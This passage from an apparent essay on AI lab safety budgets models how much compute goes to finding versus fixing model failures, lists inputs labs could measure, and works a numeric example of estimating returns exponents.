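Gan doesn't divide safety compute between finding and fixing failures, but the size of the safety budget could matter more than the split. Suppose half of safety compute goes to finding and fixing failures, and a third of that half goes to finding them. Finding failures then uses 0.8% of the lab's compute if safety gets 5%, and 2.5% if safety gets 14.77%. If safety stayed at 5% and the share for finding failures rose from a third to a half, finding them would still use only 1.25% of the lab's compute, and less would be left for fixing them.

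### The missing inputs

No lab appears to publish the figures needed to use these models. Labs could measure some of them fairly easily.

| Input | What a lab could do |
| --- | --- |
| How quickly returns to discovery and repair fall | Run each at two budgets and compare the results |
| How many failures one repair covers | Test it on variations and on whole families kept out of training |
| How often old failures return | Replay old attacks on every new version |
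| The cost of finding failures sooner and ending incidents faster | Record compute and staff time alongside response times |
| What attackers spend and gain | Measure the cost of attacks on its own models, and estimate the gains |
| The harm a failure causes | Use incident records for common failures, and expert judgement for catastrophic ones |
| How much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe | No accepted method exists |

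A lab could start by estimating the exponents in the simple formula. Suppose a search finds 100 distinct failures with 1,000 GPU-hours and 123 with 2,000. The exponent a is then log₂(1.23), or about 0.3. If the larger search had found 115 failures, a would be about 0.2, and if it had found 132, a would be about 0.4. The lab could estimate b by doubling the compute for a repair and measuring how much more of a held-out test the repair blocks. If b is 0.6, the best share for discovery would be 25% when a is 0.2 and 40% when a is 0.4. In either case, a lab that spent one-third on discovery, the best share when a is 0.3, would lose less than 2% of the possible protection.
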